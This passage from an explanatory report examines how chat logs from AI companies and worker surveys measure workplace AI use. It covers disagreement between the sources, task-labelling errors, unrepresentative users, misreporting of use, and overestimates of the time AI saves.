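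For example, suppose that email is 10% of all work, with an AI adoption rate of 30% and one chat per email. Suppose also that coding is 2% of all work, with an adoption rate of 60% and ten chats per piece of code. The table shows the results for 1,000 instances of work if people who use AI for a task do so every time.

| | Email | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of work | 100 | 20 |
| Instances in which people use AI | 30 | 12 |
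| Chats per instance | 1 | 10 |
| Total chats | 30 | 120 |

Coding accounts for 120 of the 150 chats (80%) but only 12 of the 42 instances in which people used AI (29%). A reader who saw only the chats might conclude that people mostly use AI for coding, even though they use it for email two and a half times as often.

Chat shares would not show a fall in adoption either, since logs leave out non-users. If adoption fell by half for both tasks, there would be 15 chats about email and 60 about coding, so coding would still make up 80% of chats.

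For the same reason, chat shares alone cannot show how much AI raises productivity. Suppose AI raises output by 20% on each email and 40% on each piece of code that people use it for. Total output on the two tasks would rise by 9% at the original adoption rates, but by only 4.5% if adoption were half as high. To calculate the overall gain, researchers also need adoption rates from another source, such as a survey.

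EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, while Anthropic estimated that it takes up 27.6% of their working time. Researchers could be more likely to use Claude for data analysis than for the rest of their work, or each analysis could take more sessions, but the two percentages can't show which.

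### How closely do chats match the survey?

Bick and colleagues compared data from the three companies with the Real-Time Population Survey. The OpenAI data came from a February 2026 release that covered 100,000 conversations, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). The Anthropic data were from March 2025.

Bick and colleagues counted every case in which a worker in the survey reported using generative AI for a task, then calculated each task's share of these cases. They grouped the tasks into 332 categories so that all four sources would use the same list. A correlation of 1 means that the shares in two sources rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

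| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Worker survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the survey | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 | – |
| Correlation of rankings with the survey | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.35 | – |
| Share of the largest task | 15% | 17% | 23% | 4% |
| Share of the ten largest tasks | 53% | 46% | 61% | 22% |
| Largest task | Editing written materials | Designing computer systems or applications | Gathering information | Directing an organisation's operations |

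The companies' data don't match one another well either, so errors in the survey can't be the whole explanation. The correlation is 0.38 between OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.26 between OpenAI and Microsoft, and only 0.08 between Anthropic and Microsoft.

The low correlations in the first row overstate the disagreement because a few very large tasks strongly affect them. A single task accounts for at least half of the total squared difference between the survey and each company's data. Correlations based only on the tasks' rankings are considerably higher, and reach 0.62 to 0.69 between the companies. The sources agree fairly well on which tasks are common, but differ on how much larger the shares of the most common tasks are.

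The survey probably understates this lead, since it counts each worker once per task, however often they use AI for it. A programmer who asks for help with code 30 times a day and a manager who asks for help with a plan once a month each count once. Some of the concentration in the chats therefore reflects real differences in how often workers use AI, which the survey doesn't measure.

How concentrated usage appears also depends on how finely researchers divide tasks. Appel and colleagues report that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations, about half the 46% that Bick and colleagues found for Anthropic. Appel and colleagues used O*NET's narrower task descriptions, more than 3,000 of which appeared in the data. Timing doesn't explain the difference, because the share on the narrower list was even lower in January 2025, at 21%.

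When the data are grouped into 37 broader categories, the survey's correlation with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's data rises to 0.54, so much of the disagreement with these two companies comes from choices between similar labels. The correlation with Microsoft's data rises only to 0.21, so those data differ from the survey in more basic ways.

### Labels without a job title

OpenAI's model assigns more than 15% of chats to "Edit written materials or documents", although O*NET lists this task for only 2.4% of workers and mostly treats editing as part of broader tasks. When a chat contains only a paragraph and a request to improve it, the chat doesn't show which broader task the paragraph belongs to.

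Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot for help analysing data for a research project. On O*NET's list for professors, this belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise". But a model that classifies the request from the chat alone might well assign it to a task about finding trends in data, which is not on the professors' list.

Such labels still describe well what people ask a chatbot to do, so Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activity instead. The serious errors come when researchers use the labels to work out which occupations use AI. If they attribute all editing chats to occupations with editing on their O*NET task list, a lawyer's editing chats will make editors look like heavier users of AI than they are.

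Chin and Richmond partly avoid this problem because they know the users' occupations. They studied work messages sent from the individual accounts of people in eight fields, such as marketing, finance and engineering, who had given their role when signing up for a business account. Of these messages, 61.5% were about generic tasks that many occupations share, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. Another 21.8% were about tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8% were about tasks from other occupations.

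Of the messages that weren't generic, 43.5% concerned another occupation's work. Chin and Richmond take this as a sign that AI may be broadening people's jobs, as when a salesperson analyses customer data instead of passing it to an analyst. This is plausible, but the model labels each message before anyone compares it with the user's job, so the professor's data analysis could count as another occupation's work.

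Chin and Richmond reduce the problem by counting tasks very similar to those on an occupation's list as part of that occupation. Even so, they classify 75% of designers' non-generic messages as work from other fields. Creating marketing materials is one of the most common marketing tasks among designers, and a designer who makes a campaign flyer may be doing her usual job. The study also has no data on what people did before they had AI, so it can't show that their jobs have changed.

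### Whose chats are in the data?

Customers of AI labs have different jobs from the rest of the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its API traffic, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation occupations account for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

These occupation shares come from labels on chats, so they have the weakness that Bick and colleagues describe. A marketer who asks for a short program would count towards the computer occupations. Anthropic's survey of Claude users provides a check because it asked people about their jobs. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, close to the share of chats, so Claude does have an unusual number of programmers among its users. But managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks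 made up 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude mostly for things that O*NET doesn't classify as management.

A larger sample of chats would give a more precise estimate of what Claude's customers do, but it would still include too many programmers and too few cooks to represent workers as a whole. Researchers can give each occupation its correct weight, as Yin and Ogut do, but this can't correct for differences between users and non-users in the same occupation.

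The OpenAI and Anthropic data that Bick and colleagues used also exclude employer accounts, and OpenAI warns that its data from individual accounts probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Axios reports that work's share of messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Surveys over roughly the same period found that more people were using AI at work.

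These trends are compatible if people move their work to accounts that their employer pays for. Suppose 100 consultants use their own ChatGPT accounts for both work and personal questions. If their firm buys them accounts and they move their work there, their new work messages no longer appear in the consumer data, even if they use ChatGPT twice as much for work. Work's share of consumer messages would also fall if personal use grew faster than work use, and the consumer data alone can't show which happened.

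The choice of chat data can change the results of research on jobs. Economists use chats to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then test whether employment has fallen in the most exposed ones. Yin and Ogut ran such a test repeatedly, changing only the source of the chats. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. When they measured exposure from API traffic instead of consumer chats, the estimate became positive, though the positive result could be due to chance.

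Yin and Ogut attribute this reversal to differences in who uses the two services, since Anthropic classifies chats from both in the same way. But the services also differ in how people use Claude, because consumers type their own prompts while companies send API requests automatically. Either way, chats from one service are a poor basis for estimating how AI affects the whole labour market.

The Real-Time Population Survey is also incomplete, because it is limited to ten tasks per occupation. Bick and colleagues checked whether this distorts the overall mix of work by comparing the survey's mix with the one implied by O*NET's full task lists. The correlation was 0.88, so the limit seems to cause little distortion overall.

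It could still distort the picture of AI use. The check relies on O*NET's lists, so it can't detect work that people do outside them, and people may be especially likely to ask AI for help with tasks they were never trained for. For instance, a quarter of the messages about marketing from people in other fields were about developing promotional materials. OpenAI's data include these messages, but the survey might have no matching task.

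### What surveys of Claude's users add

Chats don't show whether AI saved time or how people feel about using it, so Anthropic also surveys its customers. It linked the answers of roughly 9,700 people to their usage logs and analysed up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June 2026. Most respondents said AI had improved their speed (86%), the range of things they could do (82%) and the quality of their work (69%).

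These percentages apply to people who have kept using Claude, not to workers in general. Suppose 200 workers try it and half of them stop because it doesn't help. If 86 of the remaining 100 say they work faster, the share is 86% among current users but 43% among everyone who tried it. Anthropic also left out infrequent users, which makes this effect stronger. Its respondents are unusual in other ways too. For example, only 12% are women.

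Respondents also estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher than the share of tasks in their occupations that Anthropic sees people doing with Claude. Anthropic suggests this is because the survey reaches heavier users and nobody does every task on their occupation's list. Claude's logs also leave out tasks that people believe AI could do but haven't used Claude for. For example, an accountant may believe that AI could check a month's invoices but never have asked it to, or may use a competitor's product for it.

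A sample of users is better suited to comparing different kinds of users. In the linked survey, people who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Anthropic found much the same result after adjusting for how long people had used Claude. Early adopters' enthusiasm is therefore less likely to explain the pattern, but Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may still be more willing to delegate.

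An earlier survey seems to point the other way. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that among people whose work had not slowed down, those who sped up the most were the most likely to worry about losing their jobs. The results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can work much faster without handing over whole tasks. The earlier survey also measured worry about job loss, while the linked one measured whether people expected AI to have a positive effect.

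The two surveys also collected their data differently. In the earlier one, 80,508 people with personal Claude accounts answered open-ended questions, and Claude inferred their occupations and productivity gains from their answers. The average gain was 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "substantially more productive". On this scale, 2 means "no change", so five of the seven points are for improvements and one is for a decline. Another 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of their productivity.

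Among those who mentioned an effect on productivity, 48% described being able to do new things and 40% described working faster. Nobody asked them directly about either effect, so these figures measure how many people mentioned each one, not how many experienced it. An accountant who described building a new tool with Claude might also have saved an hour a day on email and not mentioned it.

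## Do people report their AI use accurately?

Nearly every figure for workers outside the labs is self-reported. Workers may hide their use of AI or fail to notice it, which makes the published figures too low. They may also exaggerate it, or click through a survey without reading the questions, which usually makes the figures too high. No one seems to have measured the net effect on any national survey. There is stronger evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them.

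### Students who say their friends use AI

Researchers use indirect questioning to look for social desirability bias. They ask the same question twice, once about the respondent and once about the respondent's peers. People who won't admit to something themselves may still say that others do it, so researchers treat a large gap between the two answers as a sign of bias.

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60% said they used AI, while about 90% said their peers did. Imas described a similar gap in frequency in an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). Students most often said they used AI zero to one day a week, but their median answer about others was four to five days.

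Ling and colleagues then showed the results to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, the students said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework, and one mentioned fear of expulsion. Imas concluded that the true share of users was much closer to 90% than to 60%.

That may be too high. Students notice classmates who have ChatGPT open on their laptops, but not those who don't use it. The Hechinger Report compares this to research on alcohol, in which students often overestimate how much their peers drink. One of the 98 students also thought a few heavy users had led everyone else to assume that most people used AI.

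The wording is another problem. An article from the University of Chicago argues that the two percentages should match because they estimate the same thing. But The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share who believed that the average student uses AI. If 60% of students use it, then the average student does, and everyone should answer yes. The gap would then be 40 points even if students reported their own use honestly and judged their peers correctly. The gap in days per week is better evidence, though it could still come from students overestimating other people's use.

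Students are also a poor guide to employees. Students are assigned essays so that they learn by writing them, so using AI can defeat the purpose and may break the rules. An employer who needs a letter to a client usually cares more about whether the letter is good than whether the employee learns from writing it. Some managers disapprove of AI, and their staff may feel much as these students did, but other managers encourage it.

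### Does secrecy change the answer?

A list experiment lets people admit to something without anyone knowing which of them did it. Respondents see several statements and report only how many are true of them. Some respondents see an additional, sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.20 without that statement and 1.34 with it, then the statement is true of about 14% of people.

List experiments on AI have had mixed results. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) found that Vietnamese undergraduates concealed cheating with AI when asked directly. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied people paid to answer surveys and take part in experiments on the platform Prolific. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study.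 The list experiment estimated 14.2%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Secrecy therefore made little difference, but the share who reported using AI may still have been far too low. Sehgal and colleagues also compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, with the times when they were completing studies. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT to help with an answer at least once. About 63% of survey respondents were also weekly users. If those weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, three to four times the share who said so.

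The gap is probably smaller than that calculation suggests. The 408 had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each during the period covered by their histories, which left many chances for them to use ChatGPT at least once and for a classifier to mislabel an exchange. Still, forgetting seems to explain much of the gap better than fear of being caught. Only 13.5% of the 408 had used ChatGPT in at least 2% of their studies. Someone who used it for one answer two years ago may honestly say they never have. A list experiment can't correct for forgetting, and Imas points out that it also doesn't help much if people don't want to admit something even to themselves.

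The same kind of forgetting could affect national surveys, especially answers from people who use AI only a few times a year. It should matter much less for routine use, which is harder to forget.

### When an evaluator can see who relies on AI

Workers may also change what they do. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". After each choice, an AI system recommended an answer, and freelancers could switch if it differed from theirs. They knew the system was right 85% of the time.

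The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would receive an offer to do it again for $20. A human resources specialist scored the workers to help decide who got an offer. Almog randomly assigned whether the specialist saw only how many of a worker's final answers were correct, or also how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be next time.

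| | AI reliance private | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers relied on AI about 14% less when the specialist could see it, and their accuracy fell as a result. Being observed did not make them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Some workers also learned that the specialist had been told of their strong track record, but this made no difference.

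Their concern was reasonable. When Almog later asked some of the workers to score each other, they marked down people who relied on AI, even though they were paid more for picking accurate partners. Switching to the AI's answer three more times lowered a person's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

This is the best evidence that concern about appearances affects AI use at work, but it isn't evidence of false survey answers. If people use AI less because someone is watching, a survey that shows lower use is correct. The tool also wasn't generative AI, and its users couldn't hide what they did with it, whereas someone who drafts an email with a chatbot on their own phone can hide that.

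Many people hide their AI use. In a survey of 180 chatbot users for *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 62% said they had used one secretly. But they told the researchers, so people who hide their AI use from a boss or colleague don't necessarily hide it in a survey. Secrecy at work is more of a problem for surveys of firms, where a manager answers for everyone. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites a McKinsey analysis in which senior executives significantly underestimated how much their employees used generative AI.

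### AI that workers don't notice

People can't report AI that they don't know they are using, such as the machine learning inside specialised software in Goldschlag's example. Generative AI can be just as easy to miss when an email program offers a finished reply or a search engine puts a written summary above its results. Someone who thinks of generative AI as ChatGPT may not count either.

Some respondents to the 2024 Real-Time Population Survey did recognise AI inside other software, telling Bick and colleagues that they used tools built into office packages, such as Microsoft Copilot. But AI may be harder to recognise in features that lack Copilot's distinct name and button, as suggested replies may. The survey can count only what respondents recognise as generative AI, so in this respect its adoption rate is a lower bound.

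Unnoticed use probably affects estimates of how many workers use generative AI much more than estimates of how many hours they spend using it. Suppose that in a group of 100 workers, 45 say they use generative AI and another 10 each read AI-written search summaries for ten minutes a week without realising that AI wrote them. Counting those 10 would raise the adoption rate from 45% to 55%. It would add less than two hours of AI use a week, raising the share of the group's 4,000 weekly working hours spent using AI by about 0.04 percentage points.

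Goldschlag notes that people's understanding of what AI means can change as the technology spreads. This could also distort the trend in reported use. If software companies start labelling familiar features as AI, more workers may report using it without having changed how they work. That could account for some of the growth in the surveys, although it can't easily explain the rise in daily use.

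### Exaggeration under pressure

In a workplace that promotes AI, the bias found among students could reverse. Imas expects that people who don't want to use AI, or don't know how, would exaggerate their use if they felt they ought to be using it. Indirect questioning would then show people reporting more use for themselves than for their colleagues. Allen makes a similar argument about executives. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of how much people exaggerate.

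If workers exaggerate their AI use, employers' encouragement could look more effective than it is. In the comparison of the United States and Europe, workers whose employers encouraged AI were much more likely to say they used it, but some may have given the answer their employer would like. In the Danish study, coworkers confirmed what the employer did, but this doesn't show that workers used chatbots as much as they said.

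Pressure can also increase AI use without making it useful. Suppose a company ranks its staff by how many prompts they send, and an employee asks a chatbot to rewrite emails that were already fine. She can truthfully say in a survey that she uses AI every day, and the company's logs will match her answer, but neither the survey nor the logs would show that the use was pointless. Similarly, in Almog's model, if evaluators rewarded reliance on AI, workers would accept its recommendations even when their own answers were more likely to be right, and accuracy would fall.

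Employees who say they use AI but don't will raise the survey figure without adding to the usage logs. Comparing the two would reveal this exaggeration, as long as the logs covered every AI tool employees used.

### Careless answers in paid surveys

Pew Research Center's tests showed that people who click through surveys for money tend to say yes, which inflates reported AI use. The share of such answers depends heavily on where researchers recruit respondents. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked people at the end of an online survey whether they had used AI to fill it in. Nobody recruited through Prolific said yes, compared with 38.8% of those recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

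Most of the MTurk workers who said yes were probably telling the truth, since a check for copying and pasting had already flagged about nine in ten of them. But Xu and Malkin suspect that some had chosen answers at random, possibly with a script. They recommend discarding the responses of anyone who says yes, because even a false yes is a sign of bad data.

The Real-Time Population Survey recruits through Qualtrics, so neither result applies to it directly. Its own figures suggest that few of its respondents say yes to everything. If such respondents made up 8% of the sample and were spread evenly across occupations, nearly every occupation should have a usage rate of at least 8%, but only 5% of animal caretakers, for example, said they used generative AI for their job. This check is rough, because some occupations have small samples and careless respondents may also give false job titles.

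Respondents could also distort surveys by having AI answer them. Sehgal and colleagues found this to be rare on Prolific, where respondents used ChatGPT for help with 1% of 712,930 submissions, and the share did not detectably rise over more than three years. About half of the affected submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed formats, which Prolific's optional AI detector doesn't check. Someone who asks ChatGPT to answer a survey about AI does use AI, but their answers about how often they use it at work may be invented.

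### Comparing answers with logs

The most direct test is to ask people how they use AI, then look at their records. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs as Oracles* with 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions. Participants ranked the ways they used AI, then donated their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in total. An AI model sorted the messages into eight types of request. In some types, users asked for a judgment or decision, such as whether to leave a job, while in others they asked for help thinking a question through.

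Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent type of request. Guessing at random among the eight types would have produced six or seven correct answers. The errors also made people seem less reliant on AI than they were. When one of a person's three most common types of request left the thinking to AI, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for types that kept the user in charge.

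The AI model may have sorted some messages into different types than participants would have. But when participants saw the results, 92% agreed that the report described their use accurately, and many were surprised by it. One wrote that they knew they asked AI what to do a lot, "but not 66% of the time!"

This shows that even regular users can be wrong about what they use AI for. For example, a worker who says she mostly uses it to check her drafts may mostly ask it to write them. The finding doesn't show that people are wrong about whether or how often they use AI, which is what the main workplace surveys ask.

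*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis, compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories. It concluded that people's answers give a workable idea of how much they use ChatGPT but tend to miss short or technical exchanges. However, the thesis did not link anyone's answers to their own history, so it could only compare groups. Overestimates by some people could therefore have cancelled out underestimates by others.

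Studies of other technology give a rough idea of how far individuals misreport their use. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with their own records. About 60% gave a range for time spent that was within 25% of the recorded figure, and 74% gave a range that close for how often they used the app. People tended to overestimate their time and underestimate their number of visits.

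If workers made the same errors with AI assistants, surveys would understate how often workers use AI and overstate how many hours of work they do with its help. But the errors may not carry over, because scrolling through videos is different from asking for help with a letter. A worker may remember writing the letter but forget using the chatbot, or may count the whole hour spent on the letter as time using AI.

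Few published studies so far compare what office workers say about their AI use with logs of that use. *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of employees with Microsoft Copilot, found that they often felt they underused it, and proposed that future research check such impressions against usage data. Several of the Copilot trials collected both surveys and logs, but the published comparisons are between groups that may not contain the same people. Anthropic linked its users' answers to their logs, but the published results are mostly about how people felt about AI and what it did for their work.

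### Errors about time saved

Estimates of time saved are easier to test, because researchers can give people a task and time them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks, such as adding two numbers or summarising a paragraph, all took less than five minutes without AI.

One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them.

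| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Average time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated fairly accurately how long the tasks took without AI, but with AI the tasks took twice as long as they expected. They seem to have overlooked the time needed to write a prompt and read the answer. On the easiest tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working without it. Experience didn't correct the mistake. People who had just used AI for two tasks were more likely to believe it was faster and to choose it again.

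Yu and colleagues also compared predicted and actual use. One group predicted they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but another group, given the choice, used it for 47%. This suggests that people underestimate their use of AI and overestimate its benefits. But both comparisons are between one group's predictions and another group's behaviour, while workplace surveys ask people to remember what they did.

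METR's trial is closer to a workplace survey because its developers judged AI's effect after finishing their tasks. They still believed AI had made them faster, although it had slowed them down. There is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge how much time AI saves them than that they misjudge whether or how often they use it.

The size of the mistake is much less certain. Users in the Real-Time Population Survey only have to estimate how long last week's work would have taken without AI, and Yu and colleagues found that people could judge this fairly well for short tasks. Judging a whole week is harder, but there is no reason to expect an error as large as the one in these experiments.

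If users overestimated by the same proportion, their average saving would fall from 2 hours and 13 minutes a week to about 18 minutes. That would be hard to reconcile with Microsoft's experiment, in which a Copilot licence reduced the time people spent on email alone by 1.3 hours a week.
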